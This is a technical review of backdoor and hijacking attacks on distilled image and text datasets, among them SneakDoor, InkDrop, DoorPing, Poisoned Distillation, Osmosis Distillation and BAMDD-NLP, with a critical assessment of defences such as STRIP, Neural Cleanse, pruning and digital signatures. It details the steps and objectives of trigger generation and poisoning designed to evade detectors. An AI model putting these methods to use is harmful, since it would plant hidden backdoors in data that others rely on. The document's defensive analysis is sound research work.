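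The next table gives the results for simple-trigger with a white patch covering the whole image. Each cell shows the clean test accuracy (CTA), then in how many of the three runs the backdoor still worked. Chung and colleagues report these counts as average attack success rates (ASRs). A single model can score only 0% or 100% on a blank white square, so an average of 66.67% with a standard deviation of 47.14 means that the backdoor still worked in two of the three runs.

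| Dataset and number of distilled images | No defence | SCAn | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | STRIP cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 29.0%, 3 | 28.3%, 2 | 25.4%, 2 | 22.2%, 2 | 25.7%, 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 33.8%, 3 | 34.5%, 3 | 32.3%, 1 | 29.0%, 1 | 26.9%, 0 |
| GTSRB, 430 | 42.0%, 2 | 33.5%, 1 | 27.2%, 1 | 14.0%, 1 | 35.1%, 1 |
| GTSRB, 2,150 | 74.1%, 3 | 76.9%, 3 | 45.9%, 1 | 44.9%, 1 | 83.4%, 0 |

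A difference of one run means very little, because one of the three models trained on the smaller GTSRB dataset lost the backdoor without any defence. Only the STRIP cleaner made a clear difference. The backdoor worked in 11 of 12 undefended runs and in one of 12 runs after cleaning.

Chung and colleagues nevertheless judge these defences ineffective because they reduce accuracy. They say that, for CIFAR-10 with 100 images, the methods that reduced the ASR also lowered the CTA by more than 7%. For the STRIP cleaner, this is true only as a relative loss, because the CTA fell by about three percentage points, from 29.0% to 25.7%, while the ASR fell from 100% to 0%. For SCAn, it is true as neither a relative nor an absolute loss. On the larger GTSRB dataset, the STRIP cleaner removed the backdoor in all three runs and the CTA rose by nine points.

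The 16-by-16 patch is a more realistic trigger. All four methods lowered its average ASR on all four distilled datasets, but none removed the backdoor consistently. On CIFAR-10 with 100 images, for example, the STRIP cleaner cut the average ASR from 81% to 41%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Chung and colleagues suggest that defences may work better on larger distilled datasets, which would make sense if a lack of images is part of the problem.

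Relax-trigger's pattern is fainter and was harder to remove. Each cell below shows the CTA, then the ASR.

| Dataset and number of distilled images | No defence | SCAn | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | STRIP cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 26.3%, 42.1% | 27.2%, 55.6% | 26.2%, 44.6% | 21.1%, 6.0% | 25.1%, 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 34.0%, 90.9% | 35.4%, 82.6% | 33.2%, 58.2% | 32.5%, 29.0% | 34.3%, 83.4% |
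| GTSRB, 430 | 37.5%, 69.1% | 36.9%, 53.7% | 23.9%, 28.3% | 13.4%, 25.1% | 30.9%, 50.5% |
| GTSRB, 2,150 | 75.4%, 65.3% | 82.5%, 70.5% | 65.8%, 61.8% | 40.0%, 26.0% | 72.4%, 63.8% |

Spectral signatures lowered the attack success rate the most on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 500 images, it cut the rate by about two-thirds, to 29%, and reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points. This is a useful reduction, but the remaining backdoor is still dangerous. On GTSRB, accuracy fell by 24 and 35 points, which would make the data nearly useless.

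The experiments don't show whether the cleaning methods found the backdoored images, because Chung and colleagues do not report how many images each method deleted or which ones. Deleting any images from a set of 100 changes the trained model and might weaken a fragile backdoor by accident. A control that deleted the same number of images at random would separate this effect from that of finding the backdoored images.

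The ResNets were also poor classifiers on three of the four datasets, with an accuracy between 23% and 42% before any defence. Only the larger GTSRB dataset produced models that might be accurate enough to use. On those models, the STRIP cleaner stopped the white square but had almost no effect on relax-trigger.

### How SneakDoor hides its poison

The attacks in these tests use the same pattern for every image. Yang and colleagues designed SneakDoor to make a different, faint pattern for each image and to poison images that already resemble the target class.

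The attacker chooses the source and target classes based on the most common mistake of a network trained on clean distilled data. If the network often mistakes cats for dogs, for example, the attacker needs only a small change to make it classify a cat image as a dog.

A second network, the generator $G$, then learns to produce that change. For a source image $x$, the triggered image is

$$\tilde x=x+\alpha\,G(x),\qquad \|G(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

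The limit $\varepsilon$ caps the generator's output at every pixel, and the constant $\alpha$ scales it down further. The attacker redistils only the target class, mixing in some triggered images, so the synthetic images of all other classes stay clean.

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the distilled images change little. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance in feature space from any source image to the clean target class. The trigger can move an image's features by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ depends on $\alpha$ and on how sharply the features respond to pixel changes. A triggered image therefore lies at most $\gamma\varepsilon+\delta$ from the clean class. If a share $\rho$ of the mixture is triggered, the average distance is at most $\rho(\gamma\varepsilon+\delta)$.

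Their second result extends this to the distilled images. The difference between the clean and poisoned synthetic sets, measured by their features, is at most

$$\frac{L_f^2\,\rho\,(\gamma\varepsilon+\delta)}{\lambda\,\mu_R}$$

where $L_f$ limits how fast the features can change, $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty term in the distillation objective, and $\mu_R$ measures how strongly that penalty curves.

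The bound explains the attack's design, since a close pair of classes keeps $\delta$ small and a faint trigger keeps $\varepsilon$ small. But it doesn't prove that a detector will fail, because a small difference may still be detectable. The bound also requires a penalty term. The usual form of distribution matching, which Yang and colleagues state in the same paper, has none, so $\lambda$ is zero and the bound gives no limit. The attack also needs a relatively high poisoning rate, which works against stealth because the bound grows in proportion to $\rho$.

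### What the stealth scores measure

Yang and colleagues measure stealth in three ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the pixels of a clean image with those of its triggered version, and is higher when they differ less. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and contrast, and equals one when the images are identical. A version of the Inception Score measures how far a network's prediction for an image differs from its average prediction. Yang and colleagues treat a low Inception Score as stealthy because it suggests that the image is harder to recognise.

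On STL10, SneakDoor had the highest PSNR and SSIM of the attacks they compared, with all four distillation methods. NaiveAttack and simple-trigger had slightly lower Inception Scores. For CIFAR-10 distilled by distribution matching, Yang and colleagues also tested versions of SneakDoor without one of its two main components:

| Version | CTA | ASR | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SneakDoor | 0.626 | 0.989 | 73.2 | 0.662 |
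| Arbitrary pair of classes | 0.591 | 0.995 | 65.9 | 0.129 |
| Fixed pattern, as in DoorPing | 0.621 | 0.988 | 59.8 | 0.082 |

Choosing an easily confused pair improved accuracy and both stealth scores. Yang and colleagues say that an arbitrary pair slightly reduces the ASR, but their table shows a small increase. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could therefore apparently choose a more harmful pair of classes without lowering the ASR, though the attack would be less stealthy.

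The absolute scores are hard to interpret. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a PSNR of 73.2 means a root-mean-square pixel difference of about 0.06, which is smaller than an ordinary image file can store. Such an image should have an SSIM of almost exactly one, but the table gives 0.662. DoorPing's score is just as puzzling, because an image with only four of its 1,024 pixels changed should also have an SSIM near one. Yang and colleagues may have used a different scale or a larger DoorPing trigger, so the ranking is more informative than the values.

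PSNR and SSIM compare clean and triggered test inputs, so they measure how well an attacker could hide the trigger when using the backdoor later, not how easily a recipient could detect the backdoor in the distilled images.

### Defences tested against SneakDoor

Yang and colleagues tested five defences on three image sets and four distillation methods, for twelve combinations per defence. They describe two of the defences as dataset-level, but all five work on the trained model or change how it trains, and none examines the distilled images.

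For each class, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class, then looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. PIXEL is a later method for reconstructing triggers. Both give an anomaly index, and Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index is above 2. SneakDoor's scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.91 for Neural Cleanse and from 0.77 to 1.95 for PIXEL. Scores below 2 are to be expected from methods that search for a single pattern, since SneakDoor makes a different pattern for each image. However, without scores for clean models, it is unclear whether values close to 2 were already unusual.

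ABS stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from those that strongly increase the output for one class. Yang and colleagues describe the success rates of these reconstructed triggers as uniformly low. Eleven of the rates were between 0.14 and 0.35, but the rate for CIFAR-10 with DAM was 0.57.

The other two defences try to remove the backdoor. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) removes neurons that seem to support it, and proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) plants a harmless backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. Each cell gives the CTA, then the ASR.

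| Dataset | Defence | Distribution matching | Gradient matching | IDM | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.626, 0.989 | 0.537, 0.996 | 0.643, 0.975 | 0.591, 0.979 |
| | RNP | 0.233, 0.549 | 0.387, 0.134 | 0.442, 0.287 | 0.575, 0.985 |
| | PDB | 0.139, 0.138 | 0.100, 0.000 | 0.319, 0.419 | 0.066, 0.030 |
| STL10 | None | 0.598, 0.973 | 0.565, 0.998 | 0.658, 0.979 | 0.532, 0.992 |
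| | RNP | 0.279, 0.063 | 0.396, 0.896 | 0.489, 0.589 | 0.496, 0.849 |
| | PDB | 0.472, 0.043 | 0.115, 0.010 | 0.265, 0.004 | 0.129, 0.031 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 0.503, 1.000 | 0.432, 1.000 | 0.517, 1.000 | 0.482, 1.000 |
| | RNP | 0.270, 0.060 | 0.245, 0.020 | 0.345, 0.920 | 0.332, 0.760 |
| | PDB | 0.103, 0.000 | 0.057, 0.000 | 0.080, 0.160 | 0.054, 0.000 |

Yang and colleagues say that both methods suppress the attack but greatly reduce accuracy. The results clearly show the loss of accuracy, but RNP left an ASR of at least 0.76 in five of the twelve combinations. PDB kept the ASR at or below 0.16 in all but one, mostly by ruining the model. Accuracy near 0.1 on a ten-class problem is no better than guessing, so a low ASR there has little value. The best compromise was PDB on STL10 with distribution matching, where the ASR fell from 0.973 to 0.043 and accuracy fell by about 13 points.

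Training a different network sometimes weakened the attack with less loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained three other networks on the distilled datasets. AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 data distilled with IDM, had an attack success rate of 0.539 and was slightly more accurate than the original network. But the rate was at least 0.9 in 21 of 27 cases, excluding gradient matching, which gave poor models, so a recipient can't rely on changing the network to weaken the attack.

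### InkDrop

Yang and colleagues built InkDrop on the same idea, with a more selective choice of images. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original data and choose a target class $\tau$.
2. Average the network's predictions over the target-class images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence. The result, $q_\tau$, is a typical prediction for that class.
3. For every other class $o$, measure the average distance $\mathcal{I}_{o\to\tau}$ between its predictions and $q_\tau$, and the share $\pi_{o\to\tau}$ of its images that the network already assigns to $\tau$. The source class is the one with the lowest value of $\mathcal{I}_{o\to\tau}-\lambda\,\pi_{o\to\tau}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of existing mistakes.
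4. Keep only the source images to which the network gives the highest probability of belonging to $\tau$.
5. Train a second network to make a small change to each of these images.
6. Mix some of the changed images with the clean target-class images, distil the mixture, and distil every other class from clean data.

The training in step 5 has four aims. Two are to move an image's features and predicted probabilities towards those of the target class, and the third is to keep the pixel changes small. Because people notice some small pixel changes more than others, the fourth is to limit visible differences as measured by LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of a trained network. Poisoning only the images closest to the target class lets the attacker use weaker changes than a random selection would require.

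The four aims apply directly only to the changed photographs, not to the distilled images. Yang and colleagues' definition of stealth also requires the distilled dataset to look like a clean one and give similar measurements. InkDrop addresses this indirectly, by making the poisoned photographs so similar to the target class that they should have little effect on the distilled images.

The attack worked in all fifteen combinations of five image sets and three distillation methods, at 50 images per class. The lowest attack success rate was 0.933, on STL10 with IDM. Accuracy stayed within five points of that of models attacked with NaiveAttack. Those models are a rough stand-in for clean ones, because NaiveAttack mostly failed to implant a backdoor. A recipient who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

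The comparisons with DoorPing need some caution. For Tiny-ImageNet with IDM, DoorPing's ASR is 1.000 in the InkDrop paper and 0.089 in the SneakDoor paper, although the accuracy is the same. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the two papers used different set-ups.

Both attacks also complicate detecting a backdoor in the dataset, because their triggers may partly work on models trained on clean distilled data. To that extent, the weakness lies in the model's ordinary confusion between two classes. The distilled images contain no trace of it, so a detector could correctly find nothing and the attack could still succeed.

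### Comparing the distilled images with clean data

A recipient with some clean photographs can test the dataset using the distribution-matching objective, by passing the photographs and the synthetic images through many random networks and measuring how much their average features differ in each class. If the attacker poisoned only the target class, that class should match the clean photographs less closely than the others do.

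This check would partly avoid the small-sample problem, because the average of ten synthetic images optimised to reproduce the class average should be much closer to it than the average of ten randomly chosen photographs. The main uncertainty then comes from the recipient's clean photographs. In the example with 2,000 features, 50 photographs per class would give an error of about 6.3 units and 500 would give about two. A customer who supplied the original data could calculate the averages exactly.

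SneakDoor might be vulnerable to such a test because of its high poisoning rate. With one triggered image for every two clean ones, the poisoned average lies a third of the way from the clean target class to the triggered images. That distance could be small if random networks produce similar features for the two classes, and an attacker who expected the test could use less poison. The idea follows from the distillation objective, but experiments would be needed to establish how much poison it can detect. It also wouldn't apply directly to performance matching, which doesn't match the averages.

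Yang and colleagues recommend anomaly detection during distillation, reproducible pipelines and records of where a dataset came from. Against a dishonest distiller, anomaly detection has the same weakness as input filtering, because it would run on the attacker's computer. Reproducible pipelines offer more protection when the customer holds the original data, because the customer can repeat the distillation and compare the results class by class. The two versions won't be identical if they start from different random noise, so the customer would need several clean runs to learn how much variation is normal.

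## What can a recipient do when someone else did the distilling?

A recipient can detect tampering in transit by checking a digital signature, but has no equally reliable way to detect a backdoor inserted before the publisher signed the dataset. Repeating the distillation can expose a dishonest distiller if the recipient has the raw data. Without it, the recipient has to rely on checks of the trained model and its inputs, and these checks have detected some published attacks and missed others.

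### Altering a released dataset without the raw data

In *Poisoned Distillation* (2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in clean distilled datasets made by someone else. The paper appears to be the published version of *Dark Distillation*, the 2025 preprint that described the threat of distilled datasets being altered in transit.

The difficulty for the attacker, who has only the distilled images, is that the trigger must later work on real photographs. But a distilled dataset contains enough information to train a classifier, and the classifier's features for a class say a good deal about what real members of that class have in common. The attack recovers this information from the classifier:

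1. Train a network on the clean distilled dataset.
2. For each class, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network assigns the image to that class. Repeat this to get five images per class, which the paper calls conceptual archetypes.
3. Stamp a small patch in the lower right corner of each archetype.
4. Adjust the distilled images so that a network trained on them assigns the stamped archetypes to the target class, but otherwise learns much as it would from the clean dataset.
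5. Train the attacker's network a little further on the clean dataset, and repeat from the fourth step for ten rounds.

The fourth step minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}}$$

The backdoor loss is low when the network assigns stamped archetypes to the target class. The trajectory loss measures the distance between the gradients that the clean and altered datasets produce, as in gradient matching. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Their formula for the backdoor loss contains the network and the stamped archetypes but not the distilled images, so the paper does not specify exactly how this loss changes the images, though backpropagating through a training step would be one way.

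Although the archetypes don't look like real objects, they lie close to real images of the same class in a plot of network features for MNIST. A rule that links the patch on an archetype to the target class should therefore also apply to the patch on a real image.

The table gives some of the results for a recipient who trains a ConvNet, the same kind of network the attacker used, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The first entry in the CIFAR-100 column is for gradient matching with image augmentation.

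| Dataset, distillation method and images per class | Accuracy, clean distilled data | Accuracy, altered data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching, 1 | 27.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching, 10 | 42.6% | 35.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trajectory matching, 10 | 51.7% | 37.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, distribution matching, 50 | 54.2% | 35.3% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, gradient matching, 50 | 97.7% | 89.3% | 100% |
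| CIFAR-100, augmented gradient matching, 10 | 23.3% | 8.4% | 41.9% |

The backdoor nearly always works, but it greatly reduces accuracy. The 19-point loss with distribution matching is hard to call acceptable, though Yang and colleagues describe the loss that way. A recipient who knew what accuracy to expect would notice that something was wrong. Even the two-point loss in the first row is several times the usual variation between runs. But an attacker could choose a smaller $\alpha$ to protect accuracy, since the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high over most of the range Yang and colleagues tried.

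The attack is also less general than the paper claims. When the attacker used AlexNet, VGG11 or VGG16 instead of the ConvNet, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to between 18% and 77%. Changing the recipient's network mattered less. With gradient matching at ten images per class, the ASR was 41% on AlexNet, 88% on ResNet18 and about 100% on three other networks. But several of these networks classified images barely better than guessing, with or without the attack.

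The whole attack took 41.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card for CIFAR-10 with one image per class, so someone who controls a download site could alter a dataset almost as soon as it arrived.

The paper reports no tests of defences. Yang and colleagues show clean and altered images side by side and note that users may struggle to see the difference without such a comparison. They hope others will develop defences, but a good defence against this particular attack already exists and doesn't involve machine learning.

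### Signatures and checksums

A checksum is a short string computed from a file with a cryptographic hash function. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different checksum, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to alter a file while keeping its checksum. The owner of a distilled dataset publishes the checksum, and the recipient computes it again after downloading the file. If the two checksums differ, the file has changed.

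Checking a dataset against its published checksum works only if the attacker can't change the checksum too, and someone who controls the download page can replace both. A digital signature avoids this problem. The owner signs the checksum with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a new one without the private key. The recipient still has to get the public key from a source the attacker doesn't control.

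If the owner's private key is safe, a valid signature rules out the whole class of attacks to which *Poisoned Distillation* belongs. The check compares files without assessing their contents, so it works however faint the trigger is and however little the attack reduces accuracy. This follows from the threat model and doesn't require an experiment on images.

The signature should cover everything that affects training, including the training instructions. For decoupled methods, that means the soft labels as well as the images, since an attacker could try to plant a backdoor by changing labels alone. The signature should also cover the accuracy that the owner measured. Recipients should verify the files before resizing or converting them, because either step changes the checksum. Yang and colleagues expect distilled datasets to be stored on many devices and passed between users, and in that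 case each new recipient should check the owner's signature.

A signature lets the recipient check that a file is the one the distiller released. It doesn't protect against a dishonest distiller, who can sign a backdoored dataset, or an honest one who missed poison in the raw data. It does prevent the distiller from later denying that the file was theirs, which may deter a company with a reputation to lose.

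### Repeating or auditing the distillation

A customer who supplied the raw data can distil them again, but they hired the service to avoid this work, and if they repeat all of it they may as well use their own result. Repetition makes more sense for an independent auditor who checks a dataset once on behalf of many users, or as an occasional check on a service that a customer uses often.

To rerun the distillation and compare the results exactly, an auditor would need the code, the software versions, the starting images and every random choice. Even then, graphics processors may round numbers differently, and small differences can grow over hundreds of iterations. The auditor therefore has to accept some deviation, and an attacker could hide a trigger within it.

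Checking short stretches of the run should reduce the computation and the deviation. For example, the distiller would save the synthetic images every ten rounds, and the auditor would restart from some of the saved versions and repeat the next ten rounds. A 400-round run has 40 such stretches. If an attacker had to interfere in at least a quarter of them, an auditor who checked eight at random would catch the attack about 90% of the time, with a fifth of the computation a full rerun would need.

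Any of these checks would expose DoorPing, because it poisons the data in every round. An attacker could try to interfere less often, but Liu and colleagues found that when they optimised the trigger only once, its ASR fell sharply after several rounds, which suggests that the attacker has to keep adapting the trigger. Interfering only near the end might still be enough, so an auditor should always check the final rounds. The auditor should also choose the random seeds and the starting images, since a distiller could plant a trigger in the images or through a seed chosen for that purpose. This scheme is an inference from how distillation and DoorPing work.

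Repeating the distillation only shows that the distiller followed the stated procedure. If the customer's raw data are poisoned, a faithful repetition will reproduce the backdoor, and the two distilled datasets will match.

A customer might also weaken an attack by supplying less data. Liu and colleagues varied the share of the original dataset used in distillation from 20% to 100%. At 20%, both their attacks were relatively weak in almost all settings. With gradient matching and AlexNet on STL10, clean accuracy hardly changed (0.305 to 0.319), while the ASR rose above 0.811 only once the share exceeded 40%. But with gradient matching and the ConvNet on SVHN, where accuracy was similarly flat, DoorPing's ASR was 1.000, so a customer couldn't rely on supplying less data.

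### Searching the trained model for a trigger

A buyer without the raw data can still examine the model they train. In Neural Cleanse, one of the defences tested against SneakDoor, the defender searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that turn clean images $x$ into members of each class $c$ while covering as few pixels as possible:

$$\min_{m,t}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(c,\,f(x\cdot(1-m)+t\cdot m)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

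Getting a model to classify a truck as an airplane normally requires changing a good part of the picture, but a small patch is enough if the model contains a backdoor for "airplane". The defender therefore compares the mask sizes of all classes using an anomaly index, which is the distance of each size from the median divided by a robust estimate of the normal spread (1.4826 times the median absolute deviation). If the median mask covers 50 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 8 pixels and the airplane mask covers 12 pixels, the index for "airplane" is 38 divided by 11.9, or 3.2, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

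In ABS (artificial brain stimulation), the defender raises the activation of one neuron at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and checks whether the score of one class climbs far above the rest. If so, the defender searches for an input pattern that activates this neuron and stamps the pattern on clean images. If the model assigns most of these images to the same class, the pattern is probably a trigger.

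Liu and colleagues tested nine defences on the model, its inputs and the distilled dataset, and conclude that none of them effectively mitigates their attacks. These attacks include DoorPing, which looks like an easy target for both searches because it uses a four-pixel patch optimised to drive a single neuron.

One possible reason is that a network trained on 100 synthetic images may be so easily misled that a small pattern can make it predict any class. The target class then wouldn't stand out, and Neural Cleanse has only ten mask sizes to compare. As with SCAn, distilling some trusted data with the same method would show which scores are normal. A search also returns only one pattern, while DoorPing's earlier triggers keep working.

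Spreading the trigger over more neurons should make it harder for ABS to find, because ABS stimulates neurons one at a time, but Liu and colleagues found that this also weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10 with the original distillation method and AlexNet, the ASR was 0.999 with one neuron, 1.000 with two, 0.665 with five and 0.440 with ten. Optimising a trigger for ten neurons also took about 40 times as long per round as for one.

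Neither search suits relax-trigger well. Its pattern covers the whole picture, so there is no small mask for Neural Cleanse to find.

### Repairing the model or its training

A recipient can try to remove any backdoor without first finding its trigger. Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that clean images rarely activate. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activation and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. Further training on clean images then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

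That assumption may not hold for DoorPing, which picks its neuron by the size of the attached weights and does not require the neuron to be inactive on clean images. If clean airplane images also activate the neuron, pruning will leave it in place.

Neural attention distillation needs two copies of the suspect model. (It is a form of knowledge distillation.) The defender trains one copy further on a small set of clean images, which should weaken the backdoor somewhat, and uses it as the teacher. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images with an extra penalty:

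$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(\text{clean data})+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A^{l}_{\text{teacher}}}{\|A^{l}_{\text{teacher}}\|}-\frac{A^{l}_{\text{student}}}{\|A^{l}_{\text{student}}\|}\right\|$$

Here $A^{l}$ is the attention map of layer $l$, which records how strongly the layer responds to each part of the picture, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. A backdoored model responds too strongly to the corner with the patch. Matching the teacher's maps should move the student's attention back to the object.

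In Liu and colleagues' tests, attention distillation left every model at about chance accuracy. A model that can only guess is useless with or without a backdoor, so the result is weak evidence for or against the method. The collapse is also odd, because a model trained on 100 synthetic images should normally become more accurate when it trains further on real ones. An unsuitable learning rate or too little clean data could explain the result better than any property of DoorPing.

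Chung and colleagues also included attention distillation among the eight defences they tested, and report that relax-trigger evades all eight. Simple-trigger broke some of them and weakened the others. This is better evidence that a backdoor can survive attention distillation, but they use "evades" broadly. Spectral signatures, also among the eight, weakened relax-trigger considerably on one distilled dataset with little loss of accuracy. Neither study clearly shows attention distillation removing, or failing to remove, a distilled backdoor from a reasonably accurate model.

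Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) acts while the recipient trains the model, a stage that the dishonest distiller doesn't control. Networks tend to learn the link between a trigger and its class much faster than they learn ordinary categories. The defender exploits this in two stages:

1. Train for a few epochs, but reverse the direction of learning for any image whose loss falls below a set level. Ordinary images hover around that level, while poisoned ones drop below it. Set aside the small share with the lowest loss, typically 1%.
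2. Continue training normally on the other images, and train in the opposite direction on those set aside, so that the network unlearns them.

On a distilled dataset of 100 images, 1% is a single image. The defender could set aside more, but if all ten images of the target class carry the backdoor, the model would have to unlearn the whole class. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes training-time defences as ways of splitting the data into two pools, and proposes updating the split continually during training. A better split can't help much when every image in the class carries the backdoor, which fits with Chung and colleagues' conclusion that ABL, like fine-pruning, failed to stop relax-trigger.

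Fine-pruning and attention distillation also need clean real images, which a buyer of distilled data may not have. A buyer who has several hundred could add them to the training set instead, and would need to check that repairing the model works better than doing that.

### Filtering the inputs of a trained model

The original version of STRIP screens each input to the trained model. The defender blends the input with $N$ different clean pictures, runs the blends through the model and computes the average entropy of its predictions:

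$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log p_{n,c}$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the $n$-th blend. The entropy is high for an ordinary input and low when a strong trigger holds the prediction at the target class. The defender rejects inputs below a cut-off, which they set by deciding how many ordinary inputs they can afford to reject by mistake.

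STRIP had near-zero error rates against DoorPing's final trigger in most of the settings Liu and colleagues tested, but in two it missed every triggered input. A recipient doesn't know the trigger, so they can't tell beforehand whether STRIP will work in their setting.

Liu and colleagues then got around the filter with an earlier trigger from the same distillation run, which raised STRIP's miss rate to 0.595 while the ASR was still 0.767. An attack succeeds only if a triggered input passes the filter and also fools the model. Between 36% and 60% of triggered inputs do both, depending on how much the inputs that pass the filter overlap with those that fool the model. The lower end seems more likely, since STRIP tends to miss inputs that have a weak effect on the model.

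The filter blocks about 40% of the attempts, and the attacker has given up some reliability to get the rest through. An operator who logs rejected inputs would probably notice repeated attempts. But the attacker can choose from hundreds of triggers and test them in advance on a similar model with the same filter, so a miss rate above 0.595 may be possible.

Relax-trigger is harder for STRIP to detect, and Chung and colleagues found that it evades the filter. Blending may explain why. It halves the strength of everything in the input, so a pattern at 30% opacity drops to about 15%. At that strength the pattern may no longer control the prediction, and the entropy would then rise to a normal level.

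A denoising autoencoder changes the input instead of rejecting it. This network compresses a picture to a short description and rebuilds the picture from that. During training it receives clean pictures with added noise and learns to return the originals. The short description leaves out a small patch with unusual colours, so the rebuilt picture should lack it. Liu and colleagues found that autoencoders lowered DoorPing's ASR in most settings, but also greatly reduced accuracy.

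The loss occurs because rebuilt pictures are blurred, and a model trained on a few synthetic images copes poorly with such changes. A defender could reduce the damage by using the autoencoder only as a detector, comparing the model's predictions for the original and rebuilt pictures and rejecting inputs for which they differ. But with a less accurate model, this check would reject more ordinary inputs, because a slight blur changes many of the model's predictions.

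A related design, the De-trigger autoencoder, is trained to remove particular triggers, so the defender has to know what they are. Liu and colleagues point out that DoorPing's many triggers make this much harder.

### Hijacking a model without a trigger

All of these checks look for a trigger or its effects. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that has no trigger, in which a dishonest distiller hides a second task in the distilled dataset. A company that trains a model on it to recognise objects, for example, gets a model that also reads handwritten digits for the attacker. The attacker can then use the company's computing power for free, or for an illegal purpose for which the company may be blamed.

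The attacker first pairs each class of the original task with a class of the hidden one, such as "airplane" with the digit 0. A network then combines an original picture $x_o$ and a hidden-task picture $x_h$ into a new picture $x_c$ by minimising

$$\lambda_v\,\|x_c-x_o\|+\lambda_s\,\|F(x_c)-F(x_h)\|$$

where $F$ computes the features of a trained network. The first term makes the result look like the airplane, and the second gives it the features of the digit. The attacker cuts the most realistic patches from these pictures, joins four of them into each synthetic image, adds soft labels and refines the images by trajectory matching.

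With 50 images per class, models trained on the distilled dataset correctly classified over 96% of the hidden-task test images when both tasks had ten classes, and over 64% when both had 100. Their accuracy on the original task was within 1.52 percentage points of clean models' accuracy. An accuracy check would therefore not expose this attack, although it would expose some of the *Poisoned Distillation* attacks.

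Shi and colleagues tested STRIP with CIFAR-10 as the original task and MNIST digits as the hidden one. The entropy of the attacker's images largely overlapped with that of clean images, which is unsurprising because no single pattern forces the prediction. They seem to have applied STRIP to the distilled images rather than to the digits that the attacker would later send, so the experiment doesn't quite test run-time filtering.

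They also trained with differential privacy, which limits the effect of each training example by capping its gradient and adding noise. Lower values of the parameter $\varepsilon$ make the limit stricter. At the strictest settings, both the hidden task and the original one stopped working. Both began to recover at $\varepsilon=4$ and were close to normal at $\varepsilon=8$. The method limits the effect of individual examples, and in this attack every example carries both tasks, so it cannot suppress one and keep the other.

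Mixing in real data worked better. Accuracy on the hidden task fell little with 1% to 50% real data but dropped sharply above 70%, where accuracy on the original task also improved. Shi and colleagues consider this impractical because people who use distilled data add few real images. How impractical it is depends on what the percentages refer to. If 70% is the share of the mixed training set, a recipient with 500 distilled CIFAR-10 images would need only about 1,170 real ones. If it is the share of the original dataset, they would need 35,000, which would leave almost no reason to use the distilled images.

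A recipient could also check whether the inputs belong to the intended task. For example, a simple detector of unfamiliar images might reject most handwritten digits sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The attacker would probably respond by disguising the digits as ordinary photographs, using the same network that disguised the training images, and would lose some accuracy. Shi and colleagues' experiments do not cover either the detector or this use of the disguise.

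## Do the results hold for text and graphs?

The main result holds for text and graphs. An attacker who controls the distillation can plant a backdoor that works almost every time in distilled text or a condensed graph, and the defences tested so far weaken it without removing it. There is much less evidence than for images, though, and nearly all of it concerns this kind of attacker.

### Why text needs different methods

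Distillation algorithms can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually, but they can't do the same with a word, so text distillation needs something continuous to adjust. One option is to optimise embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words before processing them, though the results need not match any real words. The other option is to train a text generator whose sentences make good training data. The algorithm then adjusts the generator's word probabilities, and the distilled dataset consists of ordinary sentences.

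In *Backdoor Attack Against Dataset Distillation in Natural Language Processing*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) attacked one method of each kind. Dataset distillation with attention labels (DwAL) produces embeddings and attention labels, which specify how much weight the recipient's network should give to each position in a synthetic example. DiLM ("distilling dataset into language model") trains a generator to produce readable text.

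### BAMDD-NLP

BAMDD-NLP, the attack by Chen and colleagues, inserts triggers into the synthetic data during distillation, so the attacker is a dishonest distiller, as in DoorPing. They tested it on classifying news by topic (AGNews) and film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), and on judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). The recipients' models were the base versions of three standard language models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa.

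With DwAL, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.982 and 1.000, and clean test accuracy (CTA) was at most 1.3 percentage points below that of a clean model. With DiLM, which was tested only on SST-2 and MRPC, the ASR was between 0.905 and 0.941, and CTA fell by at most 2.2 points. Because these tasks have few classes, even clean models had ASRs between 0.26 and 0.45. A defence's ASR should therefore be compared with that range, not with the 0.1 that indicated no backdoor in the ten-class image tests.

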